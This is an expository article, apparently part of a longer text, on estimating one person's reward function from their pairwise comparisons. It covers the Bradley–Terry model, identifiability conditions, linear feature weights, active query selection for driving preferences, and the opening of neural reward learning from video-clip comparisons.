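# Learning one person's reward function from that person's pairwise preferences

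## What one person's comparisons can and cannot reveal

A reward function assigns a number to every item in a collection, such as chatbot answers, paintings, routes for a car or advertising slogans, with higher numbers for the items a person prefers. Researchers can't observe this function directly, so they estimate it from the person's choices. They show the person two items at a time, ask which is better, and look for the numbers that best account for the answers. The estimate is called a reward model, and the person who makes the comparisons is the annotator. Reward models came into wide use with large language models. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which annotators rank pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the rankings and then tune the language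 model so that its outputs earn a high reward.

That procedure usually pools many annotators' choices into one data set and fits a single reward model to them. Suppose half of the annotators choose a short answer over a long one nine times in ten, and the other half choose the long one nine times in ten. The pooled choices split evenly, so the model gives both answers the same reward, even though no annotator is indifferent between them. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that methods of this kind could have trouble with annotators of diverse viewpoints. One response is to estimate a separate reward function for each person. This requires knowing what one person's choices can establish on their own, before adding other people's.

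### Why people compare instead of scoring

A rating out of 100 carries more information than a comparison, which has only two possible outcomes, but people do not use rating scales consistently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that rating scales differ substantially between participants even after careful training, and that a single participant may use a different scale when the experiment is repeated on another day. Only this day-to-day change matters for a model of one person.

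Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people answer more accurately with numbers or with comparisons. Each experiment had 100 subjects, randomly assigned to give one or the other. To count errors in the same way for both groups, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. Comparing directly gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. When subjects judged distances between cities, the error was 17% for comparisons against 46% for numbers, and the median time was 84 seconds against 305. The gap in error was much smaller, 29% against 31%, for rating product taglines, the task closest to a judgement of taste. That task had no correct answers, so its "error" was the rate at which subjects disagreed with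 one another, which would be above zero simply because tastes differ.

A later study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), had the same 15 experts judge the same Chinese paintings by both rating and comparison, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when they came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. This again measures agreement between people, so it favours comparisons only if the experts share a standard. Each expert also made 612 comparisons for each aesthetic quality, against 50 ratings, although the advantage persisted in a control that equalised the number of judgements. A comparison is therefore less noisy than a rating, but it carries less information, so a person has to make many of them.

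### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from answers to rewards, one has to assume something about how the person chooses. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 used it to rate the strength of players, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two items, the model gives the chance that the person chooses A over B as

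P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. A difference of zero becomes one half, and a large positive difference becomes a probability close to 1. The person therefore usually picks the better item, but picks the worse one more often when the two rewards are close.

Suppose a person's rewards for three answers to the same question, A, B and C, are 2, 1 and 0. The person chooses A over B with probability 0.73, and B over C with the same probability, because the rewards in each pair differ by 1. The rewards for A and C differ by 2, so the person chooses A over C with probability 0.88.

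An analyst has the opposite task, since the choices are known and the rewards are not. The standard tool is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed answers would be under a proposed set of rewards. If w(i, j) is the number of times the person chose item i over item j, the log-likelihood is

L(r) = Σ w(i, j) · log σ(r(i) − r(j)),

with the sum running over all ordered pairs of items. Suppose the person compares A and B 100 times and chooses A 73 times. A model that gives A and B equal rewards has a log-likelihood of −69.3. With a gap of 1 it rises to −58.3, and with a gap of 2 it falls back to −66.7, because so large a gap makes the 27 choices of B too surprising. The maximum lies at a gap of about 1. Training a neural network as a reward model maximises the same quantity, except that the network computes the rewards.

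With only one pair, the reward gap can be calculated without searching for the maximum. It equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. For A and B this is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. For A and C it is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Setting C's reward to zero recovers the rewards 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C.

The model also predicts the person's choices between B and C, even though this calculation didn't use them. The gap between the two rewards must be 1, so the probability of choosing B is 0.73. The model can make such predictions because it has fewer free parameters than there are choice probabilities. As Fang and colleagues point out, n items have n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters. For 50 items, that is 1,225 probabilities and 49 parameters. This also makes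 the model testable, because if the person chose B over C only half the time, no set of rewards would fit all three pairs.

Dumoulin and colleagues also interpret the fitted reward in terms of probability. They assume that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution over outputs and chooses between two outputs in proportion to their probabilities, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the best-fitting reward is then the logarithm of that distribution, up to a constant. They tested this in a simulation with 32,768 comparisons, more than almost any human annotator will ever make. The artificial annotator's distribution had two peaks, and the trained network reproduced both.

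### Predicting, recovering and converging

Someone who fits a reward model to a person's comparisons may want to predict that person's next choice, recover their reward function, or be sure that the estimate improves with more answers. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee achieving another.

Predicting the person's choices is the least demanding use of a reward model. An analyst who knew the true rewards of A, B and C would always predict A over B, and would be wrong 27 times in 100 because the person's own choices vary that much. No model can do better, but a model with the rewards 20, 1 and 0 would make the same predictions and be equally accurate. A model can therefore predict new choices accurately even when its rewards are badly wrong. For some uses, this does not matter. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025)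 argues that a reward model used to pick the best of several outputs only needs to rank them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work as well.

The data limit what any algorithm can learn about a person's reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe this limit by imagining an infinite and exhaustive supply of answers. If two reward functions would produce the same answers even then, no method can tell them apart. A reward function is identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as adding a constant. Which changes are harmless depends on how the reward function will be used. Knox and colleagues study agents that act in an environment, so they treat two reward functions as equivalent if both make the same behaviour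 optimal.

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow without limit. In the running example, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.7 after ten comparisons, 0.2 after 100 and 0.07 after 1,000, so after ten answers the analyst can hardly distinguish a gap of 1 from no gap. Consistency is harder to achieve when the list of items grows along with the data, because every new item adds an unknown. For pairs drawn at random, Fang and colleagues report that the estimate still converges for all n items at once, provided that each pair's chance of being compared is at least of order log(n)/n, which means roughly n log(n) comparisons in total. With many fewer, some items tend to have no comparisons linking them to the rest.

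### What cancels out of the answers

Adding 5 to every reward in the example gives A, B and C rewards of 7, 6 and 5. The differences are still 1, 1 and 2, so every choice probability is unchanged, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of rewards. By convention, analysts set one item's reward to zero or make the rewards sum to zero, which here gives 1, 0 and −1. The zero point is arbitrary, so a person who is delighted with all three answers can make exactly the same choices as a person who finds all three useless. If the person only ever compares answers to the same question, a different constant can be added for each question, and the data then can't show how a good answer to one question compares with a good answer to another.

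The missing constant is harmless when the reward is used to choose among items on a list, but Knox and colleagues show that it can do damage when an agent's actions affect when its task ends. In one example, an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. If it instead gains 1 point per step, its best behaviour is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between stretches of behaviour of equal length cannot distinguish these two rewards.

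The size of the unit is also a convention. The model can include a noise scale s, which states how erratic the person is:

P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s).

Shah and colleagues write the model in this form and assume that the noise scale s is known. In practice it is unknown, and the usual formula sets it to 1. Doubling both the rewards and s does not change their ratios, so every probability stays the same.

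| Rewards of A, B, C | Noise scale | A over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The last row of the table, by contrast, doubles only the rewards, and the choices change. The data therefore determine the ratio of reward to noise but neither quantity by itself. For one person, this only means that the units of reward are arbitrary. It becomes a problem when an analyst compares two people. If one chooses as in the first row and the other as in the last, the second may care twice as much about the difference, or may care equally and answer more carefully.

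### When the answers yield a finite estimate

Even with these conventions, the log-likelihood may not have a maximum. Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957. There is one finite best estimate, up to the constant, if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that the person chose at least once over an item in the other group. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, restates the condition using a graph with an arrow from the chosen item to the rejected one for every answer. It must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

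The condition can fail in two ways. One is that the person never compares anything in one group with anything in the other. If we add items D and E to the example, the person might compare A with B many times and D with E many times, but never compare an item from one pair with an item from the other. The answers may show that A's reward is 1 higher than B's and D's is 1 higher than E's. If A and B have rewards 2 and 1, the answers fit equally well whether D and E have rewards 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. As Hunter puts it, there is no basis for rating the items of one group with respect to those of the other. This failure of identifiability comes from the choice of questions, so more answers about the same two pairs would not help, but some answers about A and D would.

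In the other case, the person does compare across the groups, but one group wins every time. Suppose the person compares A with B ten times and prefers A seven times, compares A with C ten times and prefers A every time, and never compares B with C. The estimated reward gap between A and B is log(7/3), or 0.85. But lowering C's reward always makes its ten losses more probable, so its estimate goes to minus infinity. More answers may well help here. In the running example, the true probability of choosing C over A is 0.12, and a single such choice would make the estimate finite.

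If the person in the example compares each of the three pairs once, Ford's condition holds only when the answers form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. This happens about 13 times in 100. Otherwise the answers agree with some ranking, so the top item has never lost and there is no finite estimate. With ten comparisons per pair, the condition holds about 98 times in 100. With any number of items, if one person compares every pair once and the answers are consistent, the method alone gives no finite estimate. Analysts commonly add a penalty on large rewards or a prior distribution over rewards, which guarantees a finite estimate. But in such cases the size of the gaps between the estimated rewards depends largely on the penalty or prior, and less on the person's answers.

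Even where Ford's condition holds, having few comparisons between two groups of items gives a poor estimate of the groups' relative positions. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues had their experts compare half of the 1,225 possible pairs of paintings in each category, chosen so that any two paintings were either compared directly or both compared with a third painting. In a simulation with substitute judgements, the ranking from half of the pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them.

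### The person who never wavers

If the person always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, the choices reveal the order of the items but not the sizes of the gaps between them. The log-odds method estimates the size of a gap from how often the choices vary. A 73 to 27 split gives a gap of 1, a 99 to 1 split gives 4.6, and a 100 to 0 split gives an infinite gap. Ten unanimous choices of A over B have a log-likelihood of −3.1 at a gap of 1, −0.07 at a gap of 5 and −0.0005 at a gap of 10. The log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero as the gap grows, without reaching it, so no finite gap maximises the likelihood. More answers of the same kind would not help, because any three decreasing rewards are consistent with them.

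Oddly, a noisy annotator is more informative than a perfect one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for comparisons between stretches of behaviour. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise carry information about the size of reward differences, while noiseless comparisons show only how the stretches rank by reward.

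Whether this loss of information matters depends on what the reward model is for. Sun and colleagues argue that picking the best of several known items requires only their order. Decisions under risk also depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should take the safe action. A person who always chooses the same way ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last in both cases, so comparisons of these outcomes cannot determine which action is right. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make the same point about binary choices in general, which show the direction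 of a preference but not its strength, so the strength must be inferred or measured by other means. Having the person compare gambles instead of single outcomes can solve this problem. Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly consistent choices between lotteries over outcomes determine the relative sizes of the gaps, as classical expected utility theory would predict.

When a person does waver, we can infer reward gaps from how often they make contrary choices only if they waver for the reason assumed in the model, which is that the two items are close in reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies very heavily on the precise form of the noise. Suppose a person firmly ranks A over B over C but is inattentive, and gives the wrong answer one time in ten whatever the pair. Each pair taken alone then has log-odds of 2.2, which the model treats as the reward gap. But if A is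 2.2 above B and B is 2.2 above C, A should be 4.4 above C, and the person should choose C over A about once in 80 comparisons rather than once in ten. The inferred gaps measure this person's attention and are unrelated to the strength of their preferences.

### Without the Bradley–Terry assumption

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what the answers reveal if we don't assume that a reward function produced them. They answer that comparison data encode, for each pair that comes up, the probability that one item is chosen over the other in the given context. Unlimited answers identify these choice probabilities whatever process produced them. Positing a reward function adds the claim that a single number per item can account for all the probabilities.

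Some people's preferences do not fit any Bradley–Terry reward. Preferences can run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and then no rewards reproduce them. An inattentive person can have a consistent ranking and still make choices that do not fit the model. Pukdee and colleagues relate whether a reward exists to how the data were produced. If the winning and losing items in each comparison are drawn independently from two sources, given the context, then a Bradley–Terry reward always exists. It is the logarithm of how common an item is among the winners relative to the losers. When someone produces the better answer by editing the worse one, the two are no longer independent, and they take this as a sign that the model may not suit the data.

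Analysts often fit the model anyway. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the result depends partly on the questionnaire. For the inattentive person, with all three pairs asked equally often, the closest model puts A about 1.6 above B and B about 1.6 above C. It predicts A over B and B over C with probability 0.84 and A over C with probability 0.96, when the true probability is 0.9 for all three. If the analyst never asks the person to compare A with C, each gap becomes 2.2, and the distance from A to C is 4.4 instead of 3.3 for the same person.

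An experiment on artificial data with known choice probabilities confirmed the pattern. It used two sets of preferences with the same closest Bradley–Terry model, but only one set fitted that model exactly. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target in both. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 where the model was right, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 where it was wrong, because more data cannot remove the error caused by a wrong Bradley–Terry assumption.

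Pukdee and colleagues also show that, after a limited number of answers, a model orders items better when the gaps between rewards are large and connectivity is good. Large gaps help because a moderate error in the estimates then leaves the order intact. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter for later use. For a plain list of items, it depends on how strongly the comparisons link the items together. On four public collections of preference data for language models, with 10,000 pairs from each and one common test set, connectivity helped to explain differences in accuracy that the gaps alone did not. These collections pool judgements from many sources, so the results apply to a single person only by analogy. But the mathematics does not depend on who gave the answers, and the choice of pairs matters especially when one person has time for only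 a few dozen questions.

### Items the person has never compared

So far we have treated the reward function as a list with a separate number for each item. This works well when there are few items and many comparisons. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public chatbot arena, in which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, however, a data set of N answers typically contains only N/2 comparisons, because each answer appears once, against one rival. Ford's condition then fails in both of the ways described above, since no comparison links one pair to another and one answer in each pair has won their only comparison. A list fitted to such data would contain no information beyond the recorded choices.

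The reward function here is a list of separate values, one for each answer. If a person has compared answers A, B and C a thousand times, any value for a fourth answer, D, fits those comparisons equally well. Inferring anything about D's reward requires assuming that it depends on features D shares with the other answers, such as length or tone.

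## A reward that is a weighted sum of known features

The simplest way to make an item's reward depend on its features is to treat it as a weighted sum of them. Suppose a chatbot writes several replies to a student, and an analyst records two features of each reply: the number of worked examples and the length in hundreds of words. A student who likes examples and dislikes long replies might have user weights of 1 and −0.5. A reply with three examples and 400 words then has a reward of 3 − 2 = 1. With d features, the formula is

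r(x) = w · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x),

where φ(x) is the list of features of item x and w is the list of the person's weights. The analyst can measure the features, so only the weights are unknown.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a choice then depends only on how the two items differ:

P(A over B) = σ(w · Δ), where Δ = φ(A) − φ(B).

A weighted sum of two known features has only two unknown weights, whereas giving each of a thousand replies its own reward would leave 999 unknown reward gaps. The same two weights apply to every reply, including those the student has never seen. The comparisons also no longer need to link all the replies, as long as they determine both weights.

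The reward must be linear in the features, but the features can be any function of the item. For example, a student may prefer replies of about 300 words. A weight on the squared distance from 300 words can express this preference, but a weight on length cannot, because it makes longer replies either always better or always worse, other things being equal.

### Which comparisons determine the weights

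Suppose for now that we know the exact probability of each choice. If one reply has an extra example and both have the same length, the difference is (1, 0), and the student chooses the reply with the extra example with probability 0.73. The log-odds are 1, so the first weight is 1. If one reply is 100 words longer and both have the same number of examples, the difference is (0, 1). The student chooses the longer reply with probability 0.38, which has log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5. We can now predict the student's choice between any two replies. For instance, if one reply has two more examples and 300 more words, its reward is higher by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the student chooses it with probability 0.62.

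If we had asked about the differences (1, 0) and (2, 0) instead, the probabilities would have been 0.73 and 0.88. Both imply a first weight of 1, but neither depends on the second weight, which could have any value.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) states the general condition. Each pair gives one linear equation, w · Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the choice probability. The equations have a unique solution if the matrix whose rows are the differences has full rank, which here means that the differences span all d dimensions. If they do not, there is a list of numbers v, not all zero, with v · Δ = 0 for every pair in the questionnaire. Adding v to the weights leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of answers to those questions can distinguish w from w + v. In the example with (1, 0)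 and (2, 0), v is (0, 1). If the differences span all d dimensions, no such v exists.

Identifying d weights therefore takes at least d different comparisons, and even many more may not be enough. If every extra example adds exactly 100 words, all the differences are multiples of (1, 1), and a million comparisons show only that the two weights add up to 0.5. A feature that never differs within a pair has no effect on the comparisons, so its weight can't be learned from them. For example, if the student only compares replies to the same question, the weight on the question's subject remains unknown.

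### From probabilities to single answers

The rank condition assumes the choice probabilities are known, but each answer is only a single draw from them. If the student is asked once and chooses the reply with the extra example, the observed frequency is 100% and its log-odds are infinite. Asking the same question a hundred times would give a usable frequency, but few people would be willing to answer it that often.

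Logistic regression makes the repetition unnecessary. It looks for the weights that maximise the log-likelihood,

L(w) = Σ log σ(w · Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is now the features of the chosen item minus those of the rejected item in the i-th answer. This is the same log-likelihood as before, with weighted sums in place of separate rewards. The student can answer a hundred different questions once each, and all the answers contribute to estimating the same two weights. When the differences span all d dimensions, L has at most one maximum. It has none if some weights, not all zero, never rank a rejected item above a chosen one, which often happens after a handful of answers and always happens with a person who never wavers.

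If the student answers 50 questions with the difference (1, 0) and 50 with (0, 1), the standard errors of the two weights are about 0.32 and 0.29. With 500 of each, they fall to about 0.10 and 0.09. Precision also depends on which questions the student answers. The differences (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) also satisfy the rank condition, but after 50 answers to each, the second weight has a standard error of about 4.5, because the analyst has to infer the effect of 100 extra words from the effect of ten. Reducing that error to 0.29 would take more than 200 times as many answers.

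A bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) restate and extend to other forms of noise in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, covers the general case. With n answers, the logistic-regression estimate ŵ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the questions. The matrix Σ scales each error by how much the questions varied in that direction, so an error in a direction that no question explored counts as zero. If the questions vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction, the ordinary distance between ŵ and w shrinks at the same rate. Halving the error then takes four times as many answers, and the estimate is consistent.

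### Pairs that arrive at random

Ge and colleagues ask what an analyst can learn without assuming Bradley–Terry noise, and whether choosing the questions helps. They assume the features lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. This fixes the units of reward and means the analyst knows in advance that more of every feature is better. The student fits this scheme if we replace length with brevity, which makes the weights 2/3 and 1/3.

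In the first setting, an unknown process draws the pairs at random. The analyst may want to predict which item in a new pair from the same process has the higher reward, or to recover the weights.

If a person never errs, an algorithm can learn to predict their choices efficiently. The person chooses A over B exactly when w · Δ is positive, so each answer shows which side of a plane through the origin the difference Δ lies on. Finding such a plane from labelled points is a classical problem in learning theory. It takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε answers to reach an error rate of at most ε on new pairs with probability at least 1 − δ.

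With noisy answers, this guarantee no longer holds for every source of pairs. Ge and colleagues prove this using a source that supplies only pairs with nearly equal rewards. The person then chooses almost at random, and the number of answers needed to find out which item is better can grow exponentially with 1/ε. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because it counts a wrong guess about a near-tie as a full error, even though the person would hardly mind getting the other item. If the differences in reward are spread out enough that near-ties are rare, the number of answers needed is again polynomial, including under Bradley–Terry noise.

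Recovering the weights can be impossible even if the person never errs. Suppose that in every pair, one reply has more examples and is also shorter. Everyone with non-negative weights chooses that reply, so a student who cares only about examples gives the same answers as one who cares only about brevity. Their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 from one of them. Their choices on such pairs are still trivial to predict, because both students always choose the shorter reply with more examples.

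The same difficulty arises in less extreme cases. Suppose the student never errs and the pairs offer only two trade-offs: one more example for one unit less brevity, or one more example for three units less. The student accepts the first and refuses the second. The weight on examples must then lie between 1/2 and 3/4, and more answers to the same two questions will not narrow that range.

Bradley–Terry noise helps here, as it does with separate rewards. A noisy student picks the better reply more often when its advantage is one extra example than when its advantage is one unit of brevity, and we can calculate both weights from the two frequencies.

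### Pairs that the learner chooses

In the second setting of Ge and colleagues, the learner can construct any pair it likes, so it can recover the weights by binary search even if the person never errs. At the start, the student's weight on examples could be anything from 0 to 1, with the rest on brevity. The learner first offers one more example for one unit less brevity. The student accepts, so the weight is above 1/2. To split the remaining range at 3/4, the learner next offers one more example for three units less brevity. The student refuses, so the weight is below 3/4. The learner then offers three more examples for five units less brevity, which splits the range at 5/8, and the student accepts. The weight is now known to be between 5/8 and 3/4, and ten answers in total would narrow the range to less than a thousandth.

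With more features, the set of weights still possible has d − 1 dimensions. The algorithm works through the dimensions one at a time. For each question, it chooses a pair whose Δ is perpendicular to a plane that cuts the set roughly in half, and it moves on to the next dimension when the current width falls below 2ε/√(d − 1). At the end, the true weights lie inside a box whose centre is at most ε away from them. This takes on the order of d · log(√d/ε) questions. For ten features and an ε of 0.01, perfect halving would take about 70 questions, and reducing ε to 0.001 would add about 30 more.

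If the person sometimes errs, the algorithm asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. The number of repetitions is on the order of 1/(p₀ − 1/2)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer when the rewards differ by only ε/√(d − 1). The theorem states a total only slightly larger than this, but its proof also multiplies by the number of distinct questions. Under Bradley–Terry noise, p₀ − 1/2 is about ε/(4√(d − 1)), so with ten features and an ε of 0.01, each question would need more than a million repetitions. This is partly because rewards in this setting never differ by more than 1, so even the clearest comparison gets a correct answer only 73% of the time.

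The same calculation undermines Ge and colleagues' conclusion that their method needs far fewer answers than logistic regression on random pairs. The number of repetitions grows with 1/ε², as the number of answers does for logistic regression, so the formula shows no faster rate. Choosing the questions does guarantee that they cover every direction, which random pairs may fail to do.

### How people want a car to drive

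It's hard to write a text with exactly the right features. It's easier to construct a trajectory with them in a driving simulator, where a program can compute one for almost any purpose. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used such trajectories to learn how people want a car to drive. They asked for comparisons because people often find it difficult to demonstrate the behaviour they want. A demonstration only shows how someone drives, which may not be how they want to be driven.

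Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the method and experiments in detail. In each question, the person sees two short trajectories of the same car. The car starts from the same position in both, and a second car moves the same way in both. The reward, added up over the trajectory, is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the edge of the road, departure from the lane, the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car.

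The algorithm starts with a uniform distribution over all weight vectors of length at most 1. After each answer, it multiplies the density at every w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, as in Bayes' rule. Weights that fit the answer badly lose most of their density, but not all of it, because the person may have made a mistake. Later answers can restore their share. Each possible question is scored by the total density, or "volume", that its two answers would remove, using the smaller of the two amounts, and the algorithm looks for the question with the highest score. The volume that one answer removes equals the predicted probability of the other answer, so the highest score goes to the pair on which the algorithm's prediction is closest to 50–50.

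The rule looks only one question ahead, but Sadigh proves that, ignoring errors from sampling and optimisation, it removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks about three times as many questions. This does not directly guarantee accurate weights, since the available trajectories may not let any strategy remove much volume.

In simulations, an artificial driver with known weights answered the questions. The researchers measured progress by the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights drawn from the current distribution. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the directions match. The algorithm did significantly better than one that did not optimise its questions, and better than one that picked the best question from a fixed set. After 200 questions, the distribution was concentrated near the true weights. Picking from a fixed set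 was no longer a disadvantage when the algorithms only had to choose feature differences and not real trajectories.

Each human participant answered only ten questions, which the algorithm used to update a reference distribution over the weights. The participants then used a seven-point scale to rate trajectories that were optimal for the learned weights and others that were optimal for slightly or greatly altered versions of them. They preferred the trajectories from the learned weights. But Sadigh reports that most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study does not show that the method can personalise a car's driving. She attributes the similarity to limitations of the features and the simulator. The shared starting point and the small number of answers may also have kept the estimates close together.

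### Better rules for choosing questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that the volume-removal rule has a serious flaw, which is that it counts showing the person two identical trajectories as an optimal question. The two answers are then predicted to be equally likely, but the person's choice reveals nothing. The rule had worked in practice because the optimisation usually stopped at a different question first. Even when the two trajectories differed, they could be so similar that people struggled to choose between them.

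Bıyık and colleagues replace volume with information gain, which is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have, on average, if the weights were known:

gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)],

where H is entropy, measured in bits. Two identical trajectories give 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Suppose instead that half of the plausible weights favour one trajectory and half favour the other. If the reward gap is 1 either way, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time, and the gain is 0.16 bits. If the gap is so large that the person is certain to choose correctly, the gain is a full bit. The best questions are therefore those that the algorithm can't predict but the person finds easy.

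In simulations with 100 random reward functions, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks. On the driving task, the simulated users gave an average of 3.5 wrong answers with information gain and 5.3 with volume removal. Real people also answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour on the two simulated ones. These studies support choosing questions by information gain, but they do not test how well the learned weights distinguish one person from another.

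Other changes made the methods more practical. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, select several questions at once, which shortens the wait between questions. However, learning then takes more questions in total, according to *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for these methods. Informative questions can also show driving that no one would want. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) avoids this by showing only trajectories that are optimal for some plausible set of weights. Researchers have since used informative questions to learn preferences about text. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) chooses the pairs of chatbot responses that most reduce uncertainty about a user's weights, and reports that 10 to 20 questions are enough.

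### When a feature is missing

All these methods assume the list of features includes everything the person cares about. Suppose the analyst records the number of examples in each reply but not its length, while the student's true weights are still 1 and −0.5. If each extra example comes with 100 extra words, the reward gap per example is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The student chooses the reply with one more example 62% of the time, and the analyst concludes that the weight on examples is 0.5. If each extra example comes with 300 extra words, the gap is −0.5, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the student dislikes examples, with more confidence the more such comparisons the student answers.

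Even if length is unrelated to the number of examples, leaving it out distorts the estimated weight on examples. Suppose the reply with one more example is 200 words longer in half of the pairs and 200 words shorter in the other half. The student chooses it 50% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, or 69% overall. The analyst estimates a weight of 0.8 instead of 1 because he or she mistakes the effect of length for carelessness. As with any wrong Bradley–Terry model, the result depends on which pairs the analyst asks about.

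Pairs whose recorded features are identical can show whether the model is missing something. The model predicts that the student will be indifferent between two replies with the same number of examples, but if one is 200 words shorter, this student will choose it 73% of the time. This check does not identify what is missing. Sadigh notes that a learned reward may never converge to the true one if the designers overlooked a feature, and proposes a way to estimate the size of the error. If the learned reward is 2 higher for trajectory B than for A, but the person prefers A, then the model's errors on the two trajectories must differ by more than 2. Many such comparisons give an estimate of how large the errors tend to be. The calculation assumes that people never answer wrongly, so it counts their mistakes as errors in the model.

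Adding more features reduces the risk of leaving one out, but each one adds a weight to estimate. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of diverse comparisons from each user has to grow with the number of parameters. If the features are the internal activations of a large language model, there may be thousands of them, and the rank condition alone would require thousands of different comparisons from one person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes extracting the features from other people's comparisons, which can keep the list short without anyone writing it by hand.

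## A neural network trained on one person's judgements of behaviour

A neural network can compute the reward from a raw description of the situation, so nobody has to list the features. The best-known early example is Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg, which learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained it from 900 comparisons of short video clips, and making those comparisons took less than an hour.

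A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the result was "a lot less elegant". The learned reward used only the robot's joint positions, speeds and motor commands. Learning it took many more answers than the ten or twenty that people gave in the studies with known features.

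### The training loop

The program that controls the robot is called a policy, and at first it moves the robot at random. The person sees two clips of the robot moving, each about 1.5 seconds long, and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discard a pair if the answer is "can't tell".

The network r̂ assigns a reward to every moment t, given what the robot senses (o) and what it does (a). The reward of a clip is the sum over its moments, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two sums into a probability:

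P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ) − Σ r̂(o²ₜ, a²ₜ)).

Suppose each clip has three moments, and the network gives them rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the first clip and 0.1, 0 and −0.1 in the second. The sums are 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they choose the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the total loss over all answers so far.

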